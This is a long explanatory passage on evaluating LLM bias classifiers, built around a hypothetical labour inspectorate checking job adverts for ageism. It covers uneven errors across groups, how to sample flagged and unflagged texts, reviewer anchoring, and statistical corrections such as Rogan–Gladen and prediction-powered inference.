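Biased texts without loaded words are easy to miss. In the Wikipedia study, the biased edits that models usually caught tended to contain a highly subjective word, as in "a brilliant demonstration", while those they usually missed had none. The models in *BAIT* also marked hindsight bias too rarely, in 7.5 articles on average compared with 11 in the reference. Claude Opus 4.8 marked it in only 1.7.

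A prompted model can detect implied bias, however. The October 2025 benchmark includes one collection of implicit hate speech and one of stereotyping sentences, and neither contains unbiased texts. The published scores imply that Llama 3.1 70B, given ten examples, missed about 2% of the first and 9% of the second. Llama Guard, a model built to screen chatbot conversations for harmful content, missed about 32% and 66%. But Llama 3.1 70B also flagged more than half of the unbiased texts elsewhere in the benchmark, so its low miss rates are partly due to how often it flags text in general.

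Coded wording is harder to flag because it also has an innocent reading. An employer who wants nobody over 30 can ask for "recent graduates", but the phrase may also simply describe a trainee post. Writers can invent new codes after a model's training ends, and a contextual clarification can list only the codes that staff already know. Some writers disguise a word by changing its spelling. One of Wang and Song's models missed 32 hateful statements about women, nine of which had altered spelling.

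A model may be unable to detect bias from the text alone when the bias lies in what the text leaves out. For example, a news report that quotes only the police can be accurate in every sentence. To detect the omission, the model needs a second report or a background fact in the prompt showing that witnesses gave a different account. A better definition of bias is unlikely to help without that information.

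A text can also mix bias with fair criticism, as in the peer reviews where Gemini missed biased remarks about language that appeared next to sound objections to method. The fair criticism supports a "no" answer. The inspectorate could ask about each sentence of an advert separately, but the model would then lack the context that makes some sentences harmless.

### The same sentence about different groups

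A classifier can have a good overall error rate and still do badly on bias against one group. In the October 2025 benchmark, which covered nine themes such as race, age and religion, Llama 3.1 70B's false negative rate was 43 percentage points higher on its worst theme than on its best. Adding ten examples to the prompt reduced the gap to 27 points. Nationality and physical appearance were consistently among the hardest themes. Without examples, the model's false negative rate for texts that targeted both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 74 points from its rate for texts that targeted only one. With ten examples, the difference was 16 points.

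These gaps reflect both the model's ability and the difficulty of the texts, because the texts about age are not the same as those about race. The model might be worse at recognising age bias, or the collection might contain subtler examples of it. With nine themes, chance also widens the gap between the best and worst themes.

Wang and Song avoided the problem by changing only the name of the group in each of 421 sentence templates. The seven groups were women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, above 95%. Yet Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.2%), which was 8.3 percentage points more than its average for the same statements about the other groups. DeepSeek Flash had a gap of 4.4 points, also for women.

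The models' explanations suggest why. They described a phrase such as "women like you" as a remark about one person, but the same phrase about trans people as abuse of a group. In 22 of Hy4's 30 misses, the explanation described the statement about women as personal or not aimed at a group, while the explanation for at least one other group cited protected status. An explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, but here the pattern matches the errors.

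The gap for women remained when the researchers added the test set's own definition of hate speech to the prompt, even though that definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition also made one model miss more hateful statements about immigrants, whom it does not list. Listing protected groups in a prompt can therefore make a model miss more hate against the groups left out, and naming a group does not guarantee that the model will treat it like the others.

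False flags varied less between groups, and most of the apparent differences disappeared when the groups were compared on identical sentences. Those differences came from reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves. The test set includes them only for some groups.

### Reclaimed words and dialect

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested GPT-4o, three other general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation on reclaimed slurs. The test used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, and labels from at least five members of the community concerned. None of the eight systems reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

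Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Posts seldom reveal who wrote them, so the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group. Giving a classifier a background fact about the author may help more than a longer definition, if the user has that information and may lawfully use it.

Dialect can act as a surface cue in the same way. Chance and Chang cite earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. Such a classifier would wrongly flag some writers more often than others because of their dialect. Testing it only on standard English would not reveal this.

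### Notes about gender-expansive patients

Uneven errors also occur in medical records. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) labelled 754 hospital notes, about half of them about patients who were transgender, non-binary or otherwise outside the usual male and female categories. They trained several classifiers but did not test prompted models, so their figures show that uneven errors can happen, but not how often an LLM bias classifier will make them. These are the results for their best classifier on 151 test notes, calculated from the published scores.

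| | Gender-expansive patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless notes wrongly flagged | 7 of 27 (26%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
| Stigmatizing notes missed | 10 of 45 (22%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Flags that were correct | 35 of 42 (83%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

The classifier had higher false-positive and false-negative rates on notes about gender-expansive patients. Its flags on those notes were still more likely to be correct, because stigmatizing language was more common in them. Someone who compared only precision, the share of flags that are correct, would have wrongly concluded that the classifier worked better for these patients.

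The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group of patients, which reduced the gap in false positive rates from 15.8 to 6.7 percentage points without lowering overall accuracy. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because flagging one more harmless note raises the false positive rate for gender-expansive patients by almost four points. A hospital that copied the method would need to know each patient's group and be willing to apply different thresholds to their notes.

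Changing the theme's definition narrowed the gap more. Many of the stigmatizing notes referred to a patient by the wrong gender, which happened in only one group. When the researchers excluded misgendering from the definition, the gap fell to less than four points before any fairness adjustment. This is a good reason to give misgendering its own question.

### Political side

A classifier may also miss bias from one political side more often than from the other. In *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to label news articles as left-leaning, right-leaning, centrist or uncertain. In a collection covering 1,022 events, with one article each from the left, the centre and the right, the model labelled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles "center", a larger share than of the right-leaning ones. A second collection of more than 30,000 articles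 showed the same pattern. A classifier with this tendency would miss more slant from the left when asked whether an article is politically slanted.

The researchers conclude that the model leaned left, so it treated left-leaning articles as normal. On some topics the pattern was reversed. Their own analysis also suggests that the left-leaning articles may have been harder to classify, because their slanted sentences usually came late.

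Articles about the same event can still differ in how openly they take sides. To separate the model's political leaning from the difficulty of the text, researchers would need pairs of texts that differ only in political direction, such as a speech and a copy with the party names swapped. This would not work for every topic, because a claim that is true of one party may be false of the other.

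## Manual review of flagged and unflagged texts

After the labour inspectorate runs its classifier on a whole archive, its staff cannot check every answer, but they can read a sample of the flagged adverts, a sample of the unflagged ones, or both.

### What each pile shows

Reviewers can estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct, by checking a random sample of the flagged adverts. This sample contains no missed adverts, so they also need to check a random sample of the unflagged adverts to estimate the false omission rate, the share of unflagged adverts that are biased.

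Neither sample gives the false negative rate, which is a share of all the biased adverts, because some of those are in each pile. The false positive rate has the same problem, since the unbiased adverts are also divided between the piles. To work out either rate, the staff need to know how many adverts each pile contains. If the classifier flagged F adverts with precision p, and left U adverts unflagged with a false omission rate of o, then

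false negative rate = U × o / (F × p + U × o)

false positive rate = F × (1 − p) / (F × (1 − p) + U × (1 − o))

In the first formula, F × p is the number of biased adverts the classifier found and U × o is the number it missed. When bias is rare, U is usually far larger than F, so a classifier with a tiny false omission rate can still miss a large share of the biased adverts.

### Error rates under the wrong names

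Even careful researchers confuse these measures. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and each agent can be publicly linked to its human owner. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 44,588 posts, judged whether each one disclosed personal facts about the owner, such as an illness or an employer, and rated its own confidence. The researchers then checked samples by hand. The last column of the table applies each sample's result to the whole group of posts it came from.

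| Posts | Number | Real disclosures in the sample | Estimated disclosures in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with high confidence | 6,220 | 331 of 376 | 5,476 |
| Flagged with medium confidence | 3,381 | 132 of 224 | 1,992 |
| Not flagged | 34,987 | 6 of 361 | 582 |
| Total | 44,588 | | 8,050 |

The paper reports a "false positive rate" of 12.0% for high-confidence flags because 45 of the 376 were wrong, but this figure is one minus the precision. The paper's "false negative rate" of 1.7%, based on 6 disclosures among 361 unflagged posts, is a false omission rate.

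The true error rates are very different. The main analysis counts only high-confidence flags, so it misses the 2,574 of 8,050 disclosures that are in the other two piles, a false negative rate of about 32%. The false positive rate is only about 2%, because the roughly 744 wrong flags come from more than 36,000 posts that disclosed nothing. If medium-confidence flags also count, the false negative rate drops to about 7% and the false positive rate rises to about 6%.

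Luo and colleagues left out the medium-confidence flags to avoid exaggerating the privacy risk. Misnaming the two rates did not affect their simulation of labelling errors, which correctly removed 12.0% of the high-confidence flags and added 1.7% of the unflagged posts. But a reader who takes the names literally will think that the classifier missed one disclosure in sixty, when the main analysis missed about one in three.

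The gap can be even wider when flags are rare. For example, a set of 10,000 texts might have 300 flags and the same error rates, with 45 wrong flags per 376 flagged texts and 6 misses per 361 unflagged texts.

| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 264 | 36 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 161 | 9,539 | 9,700 |
| Total | 425 | 9,575 | 10,000 |

About 264 flags are correct, but the classifier missed about 161 of the 425 biased texts, a false negative rate of about 38%. Its false positive rate is about 0.4%. The 38% is a rough estimate because it depends on only six misses among the 361 unflagged texts reviewed. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 0.6% to 3.6%, which would put the false negative rate between about 18% and 57%.

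A sample with equal numbers of each true label causes the opposite problem. Its recall is usable, but its precision depends on the artificial mix of labels. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025) had a small model label sentences in psychiatric notes as negative, neutral or positive from the patient's point of view. They checked 30 sentences for each label and report a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.70 for negative sentences. These scores fit a sample in which people, not the model, had labelled 30 sentences negative. The model called 6 of the other 60 sentences negative. If only 10% of the sentences in real notes were negative, the same error rates would give a precision of about 44%.

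### Stigmatizing notes at their real frequency

The macro F1 of Sethi and colleagues' trained classifier fell from 0.978 on a balanced set of a second hospital system's notes to 0.759 on the full collection, and that of a keyword search fell from 0.849 to 0.699. They suspect that training on balanced data made the classifier flag too many notes in a collection where stigma is rare. This may be true, but the same error rates can produce both of the classifier's scores. If the harmless notes in the balanced set were drawn at random from the full collection, the scores imply that the classifier missed about 3% of the stigmatizing notes and wrongly flagged a little over 1% of the harmless ones in each set. The numbers of flags in this table are estimates based on that assumption.

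| | Balanced set | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatizing notes | 2,072 of 4,144 | 2,072 of 288,130 |
| Macro F1 | 0.978 | 0.759 |
| Correct flags | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| False flags | about 26 | about 3,600 |
| Precision | 99% | 36% |

A hospital that relied on the balanced test would expect nearly every flag to be right, when almost two in three would be wrong.

However, some of those "false" flags may be correct, because the reference labels began with a word search. The researchers searched 2,083,180 notes from the first hospital for terms such as "addict" and "drunk", and found 42,641 that contained at least one. They applied written criteria to these notes, and an addiction specialist decided the unclear cases. They classified 38,552 as stigmatizing and 4,089 as harmless, for example because a note quoted the patient's own words. They labelled notes without any listed term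 "non-stigmatizing" without reading them. They labelled the second system's notes the same way.

A stigmatizing phrase that is not on the list therefore counts as harmless. Flagging such a phrase counts as an error, and missing one goes unrecorded. The estimate that the classifier missed 3% covers only notes with a listed term.

To look for mistakes in the labels, the researchers asked two versions of the model to explain their apparent false flags. One was the trained classifier and the other was the same model without training but with guidelines in its prompt. The specialist then read the explanations.

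| Result of the review | Trained model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| The flag was right and the reference label wrong | 10 | 22 |
| The flag was too sensitive or had nothing to do with substance use | 27 | 152 |
| The model reversed its answer | 45 | 1 |
| The explanation was unreadable | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 93 | 186 |

Of the apparent false flags, 11–12% were correct. The researchers credit the trained model with finding phrases such as "drug-seeking behavior", which was not in the guidelines the word list was based on.

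When asked to explain its flags, the trained model withdrew about half of them. The researchers describe this both as useful flexibility and as a lack of consistency. Their test can't show which it was, because they asked only about flags that were wrong according to the reference labels. A model that withdraws its flags whenever it is questioned would also withdraw correct ones, so the researchers would have needed to ask about some correct flags as well. Either way, an explanation that contradicts the flag does not help a reviewer understand why the model raised it.

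The review was one-sided in another way, because it corrected labels only where the model seemed to have raised a false flag. Such corrections could raise the model's score but never lower it. If a note was wrongly labeled stigmatizing in the reference data and the model also flagged it, the flag still counted as correct. To find such cases, the specialist would have had to read some of the notes where the model's answer matched the label.

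### Sampling every pile

American courts have had to deal with the same sampling problem. Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over its relevant documents, which lawyers and software may have to pick out of millions, and the other side wants to know how many they missed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), from an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers, sets out a procedure that would also suit the inspectorate:

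1. Draw 300 documents at random from those marked relevant and up to 2,500 from those marked irrelevant.
2. Mix them into a single sample that does not show which pile a document came from or how anyone labelled it.
3. Have a lawyer who knows the case label the whole sample.
4. Use the sizes of the two piles to estimate the recall, the share of relevant documents found.

Under the order, a recall of about 70–80% is consistent with a good review but does not prove one. It also matters whether the missed documents contain anything new or important. The inspectorate could apply the same test to the texts its classifier misses, since missing twenty copies of an advert it has already found matters less than never flagging one kind of ageism.

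The sample from the irrelevant pile is so large because misses are rare there. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample may contain no misses, which would make recall look perfect. People who evaluate their own work therefore have a perverse incentive to read less. In the imagined set of 10,000 texts, a reviewer who read 100 unflagged texts would have about a one in five chance of finding no bias, even though the classifier had missed 38% of the biased texts.

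Reviewers who read all 300 flagged texts and 2,500 of the unflagged ones would find about 42 biased texts that the model missed, enough to estimate the false negative rate to within about six percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,800 texts would estimate that rate nearly as well, with no need to weight the flagged and unflagged groups by size. But it would include only about 84 flagged texts, so the estimate of precision would be much rougher.

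A random sample of 385 texts is large enough to estimate a percentage of all texts to within five points, but people sometimes wrongly assume that the same margin applies to recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that 385 documents, or even 2,400, give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin several times larger. In the imagined set, a sample of 385 would contain only about 16 biased texts.

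The reviewers also have to sample every group that could contain a biased text. In an invented example from ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, software ranks 5 million documents, and people read the million that look most relevant. They mark 250,000 relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and nobody reads the other 4 million.

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
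|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

If the lawyers sample only the unread pile and assume every human label was right, they estimate a recall of 76% (250,000 / 330,000). With samples from all three piles, the estimate falls to 37% (225,000 / 605,000). The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and chose numbers that make the point forcefully, but something similar happened in a real test.

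Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, describes a comparison that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. A team of 24 people, working with ranking software, searched 45,004 documents from an opioid company. The standard check, which sampled only the documents that the software had set aside, found nothing relevant and so gave a recall of 100%. An expert then labelled 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, and by his labels the team had found only 64% of the relevant ones. The check missed the rest because the team's reviewers had read them and wrongly marked them irrelevant. The expert found only 73 relevant documents, so the 64% could be off by more than ten points, but the true recall is clearly below 100%.

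The inspectorate could make the same mistake if it used a word list to choose which adverts the classifier reads and let inspectors dismiss flags. It could then miss a biased advert because the advert contained no listed word, because the classifier answered no, or because an inspector dismissed a correct flag. Sampling only the adverts for which the classifier answered no would reveal only the second kind of miss.

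### Whether reviewers should see the model's answer

A reviewer who knows that the classifier flagged an advert may look harder for bias or simply agree. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Knowing which sample a text came from can have the same effect, so the court order mixes the two samples.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested the effect with 410 online workers. In the main part of the study, the workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes such as mistrust or advice from family. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, and others saw no suggestions.

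When workers labelled the quotes without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When they could see GPT-4's labels, the majority chose 81–87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked without suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the human labels. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

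Some of the suggestions may have corrected careless mistakes, since workers who worked alone often disagreed with one another. The experiment can't distinguish these corrections from cases where the suggestions merely persuaded workers. Either way, labels from people who have seen a model's answers are a poor basis for measuring that model's errors.

The effect seems to be weaker for more factual work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI system's labels for tables of emissions data showed only a weak tendency to report too few errors. Those with a favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Sceptics sometimes changed correct labels but were more accurate overall. The quality of the AI labels on the first three screens made no difference to how people judged the next seven.

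Langner and colleagues found that seeing a model's labels had little effect on annotators' choices even in a subjective task, labelling emotions in Polish texts. When they hid the labels from their two annotators, agreement with the model fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing them. But their first comparison used only 40 texts, and the annotators had already worked with the model's labels before the blind round. Suggestions did not save time in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

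Judging bias is closer to choosing themes than to checking tables, so the inspectorate should probably hide the classifier's answer from reviewers. The drawback is that a model sometimes detects what a person has overlooked. The Redgrave researchers showed their expert the AI's reasoning on documents he had marked irrelevant. In 151 close calls, he changed ten labels to relevant and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning would also have led him to change his "relevant" labels, and that no second expert judged whether his changes were right or he had merely been persuaded.

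*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a way to get some of the benefit with less of the risk. Gao, Monroe and colleagues relabelled short sentences in 11 languages by what each one reveals about the speaker, such as gender or having children. Annotators first judged the sentences without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed and a random selection of others, keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

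The researchers also relabeled about twice as many sentences where the model disagreed with the old labels as sentences where it agreed, which is an efficient way to find mistakes. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly at all in English and Chinese (kappa below 0.1). Not all the changes corrected mistakes, because the researchers had also rewritten the guidelines.

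The inspectorate can't estimate error rates directly from a sample like this, since disputed cases make up a much larger share of it than of the full collection. The models scored much higher when Gao and colleagues added back the sentences they had not relabelled. The inspectorate could use a sample of disagreements to improve its guidelines and a separate blind sample from every pile to measure its errors. If it then shows reviewers the classifier's reasons, it should include cases where they agreed with the classifier, have a second person decide any changes, and keep the original blind labels so it can report error rates before and after the corrections.

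## From flags to a rate of bias

If the labour inspectorate wants to report what share of the adverts in its archive stereotype older workers, the share its classifier flags is a poor estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 adverts, 10% were biased but the classifier flagged 13.5%, because it made 45 false flags and missed only 10 biased adverts.

### Correcting the flagged share

Every flag is on either a biased text that the classifier caught or an unbiased text that it wrongly flagged, so

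flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × (1 − true negative rate)

Multiplying this out and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) for medical tests, where the share of people who test positive is also a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

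The correction can be very large. With worked examples in its prompt, the 8B Llama model that read clinical notes had a true positive rate of 94.1% and a true negative rate of 47.4%. If 10% of a hospital's notes are stigmatizing, it flags

0.10 × 0.941 + 0.90 × 0.526 = 0.5675

or about 57% of them. The formula recovers the true share:

(0.5675 + 0.474 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.474 − 1) = 0.0415 / 0.415 = 0.10

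The flagged share is too high for a rare category and too low for a common one, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The errors cancel when the true share equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. For the inspectorate's classifier, that is 5 / (5 + 10), or one third. Most biases are rarer than that, so the flagged share will usually be too high.

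In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 police incident logs. After the researchers adjusted for the errors human reviewers found, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7–6.5%.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator of the formula is Youden's index, the measure of how well the clinical-notes models distinguished the two kinds of note. It equals the flagged share when every text is biased minus the flagged share when none is. For the Llama model with examples, the flagged share can range from 52.6% to 94.1%, so each percentage point of the flagged share corresponds to 2.4 points of the true share, and any error in the flagged share is multiplied by the same factor. If the denominator is zero, the flags contain no information about the true share.

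The table shows the estimate when 10% of texts are biased and the false positive rate is one percentage point higher than the user believes.

| Classifier | Denominator | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate's | 0.85 | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with examples | 0.415 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without examples | 0.135 | 16.7% |

The formula can also give an impossible, negative estimate if the flagged share is lower than the measured false positive rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one true negative rate was based on only three human labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. This avoids reporting an impossible rate, but a negative estimate is a useful warning that the error rates are imprecise or come from the wrong texts.

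Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) work through a medical case in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. A separate study had measured the test's true positive rate at 94.1% and its true negative rate at 96.9%, which gives a corrected share of 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with almost no HIV or with a share far above the raw 5.3%. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the true negative rate, which the separate study had measured on only 32 people.

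When a bias is rare, the inspectorate therefore needs labels on many unbiased adverts as well as on biased ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Telling apart false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% takes thousands of unbiased texts.

### Error rates from another collection

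Labelling is expensive, so the staff may want to reuse error rates from an old archive on a new one. Suppose that only 2% of the new adverts are biased, but the classifier still catches 90% of biased adverts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 6.7% of the new archive. The estimated rate of bias depends on which figures the staff carry over from the old archive.

| Figures from the old archive | Estimate for the new one |
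|---|---|
| True positive rate and true negative rate | 2.0% |
| Difference between the flagged and true shares (3.5 points) | 3.2% |
| Precision and false omission rate | 5.5% |

Only the first method gives the right answer, because precision and the false omission rate change with prevalence. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

The formula still assumes that the two error rates are the same in both archives, which is often doubtful. If the new adverts quote more ageist slogans in order to reject them, the false positive rate might rise to 8%. The classifier would then flag 9.6% of the new archive, and the formula would give 5.5% instead of 2%. The safest approach is to draw the labelled adverts at random from the archive that the staff want to describe.

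### False differences between groups

Two groups of texts can also appear to differ in bias only because the classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose the inspectorate compares adverts from retailers and technology firms. In both groups, 10% of adverts are biased and the classifier catches 90% of those. But it wrongly flags 5% of the unbiased retail adverts and 15% of the unbiased technology adverts, perhaps because technology firms more often describe themselves as young.

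| | Retail | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged share | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 4.4% | 15.6% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 10% | 10% |

From the flags alone, ageism seems two thirds more common in technology. Running the classifier on more adverts would only make this false difference more statistically significant. Correcting both groups with the same average error rates widens the nine-point gap, because the formula divides it by 0.8. Edwards and colleagues advise measuring and applying error rates separately for each group unless there is good reason to think the rates are equal.

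A real difference can also disappear. If 20% of the retail adverts were biased, the classifier would flag 22% of them, almost the same share as in technology, even though the true rates would differ by ten points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, on a task unrelated to flagging biased text. Two models judged whether biology answers written by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were correct. Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using separate error rates for Gemma and Qwen removed the statistically significant wrong result, but widened the intervals to about 100 points.

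High accuracy does not rule out such errors. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tests classifiers that guess voters' race from their names. The classifier most accurate on the names it labelled produced the largest error in an estimated gap between groups. Some language models also declined to label certain names, and one method of correcting for wrong labels could not remove the bias caused by missing ones. The evidence comes from a single state, but a bias classifier that refuses to label offensive texts could cause the same problem.

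### Combining many flags with a few human labels

Suppose the staff label 500 adverts drawn at random from a very large archive. They could ignore the classifier and report the share of the 500 that is biased. Prediction-powered inference uses the flags to improve on that figure:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (flagged share of the archive − flagged share of the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1. If people call 11% of the sample biased, and the classifier flags 15% of the sample but 13.5% of the archive, the estimate is 11 + 13.5 − 15 = 9.5%. The sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged adverts than the archive, so it probably contained a higher share of biased ones too. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ falls towards zero if the flags are uninformative.

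The table compares approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 500 human labels when 10% of the texts are biased. The margins follow from the two classifiers' error rates.

| Method | The inspectorate's classifier | Llama 3.1 8B, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.3 | ±10.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.0 | ±4.5 |
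| PPI++ | ±1.8 | ±2.5 |

With the better classifier, the flags reduce the margin by up to a third. With the Llama model, two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the flags, and the third, PPI++, does only slightly better than ignoring them. When 10% of texts are biased and the true positive and true negative rates are equal, both rates must exceed about 93% before the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven models could judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough for the correction to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another set of chatbot answers, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

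Design-based supervised learning is more flexible about which texts people label. The staff might label one in ten flagged adverts and one in a hundred of the rest. A statistical model predicts the human label of every advert from the flag and other known features. For the adverts that people labelled, the method then adds a correction:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being labelled

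Suppose the prediction for a flagged advert is 0.6 and the advert had a 0.1 chance of being labelled by a person. If the person calls it biased, the corrected label is 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.6. If the person calls it unbiased, the corrected label is 0.6 − 0.6 / 0.1 = −5.4. These values make no sense for a single advert, but they average out to the right share even if the predictions are poor. The staff can also use them in a regression, for example to test whether ageism is more common in some trades. They must know each advert's chance of being labelled, and that chance must be above zero.

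A third approach is a regression that treats the identity of the labeller as one of the causes of a label. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes Bayesian generalised linear models for this. For the job adverts, such a model could contain one term for the trade, one for whether a person or the classifier gave the label, and one for the combination of the two. The last term would show whether the classifier is harsher than people on technology adverts in particular. The model gives a range of plausible values for each term, which is useful when there are few labels. However, it adjusts only for the influences included in it.

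All these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that compares several models' answers instead of using human labels. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true label and other recorded facts about the text are taken into account. This is a strong assumption for bias, because Kohli's nine models shared many errors.

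*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (June 2025) was the first published direct comparison of prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues used four collections of texts, including misinformation and offensive German posts, and labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each collection, they ran a regression using expert labels for every text, then tested how closely each method could reproduce the result with fewer expert labels.

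On average, both methods had smaller errors than the same number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error of the two, but on the misinformation collection it did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. They never used fewer than 200 expert labels, because the methods became unstable below that.

More recent work tries to get more from each human label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities, not just its most likely answer, makes such estimates more efficient. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the share of misinformation among news headlines with three current low-cost models. Its method still needed 616 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with 742 for the best alternative.

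### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

Many researchers skip these corrections and analyse the model's labels as if they were correct. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including hate speech and political ideology, and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

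| | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real difference, but the labels showed one | 25.8% | 26.3% | 8.0% |
| Real difference missed | 59.1% | 31.7% | 93.0% |
| Real difference reversed | 15.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Overall risk | 50.3% | 31.2% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. It ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, which were hardly better than random labels. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than the smallest Llama model but found just as many false ones. Random labels rarely produce a false difference because their error rate is the same in every group. A model may make more errors in one group than in another, as with the retail and technology adverts.

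Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination reversed the direction. These figures are partly due to chance, since there were about 100 combinations per task. But even with only the seven best models, some combination produced a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

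The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest, at close to 70%, when the human labels gave a p-value near 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of these errors are harmless, because a second set of human labels might also have given a p-value on the other side of the threshold. But errors were also common when the p-value was far from 0.05. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a lower risk, and some models with an F1 above 0.9 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

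Larger models reduced the risk, but with diminishing returns. Using human labels to choose the best model for each task lowered the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Prompt choices such as adding examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation the researchers could explain, though they counted F1 separately, and a good prompt also raises F1.

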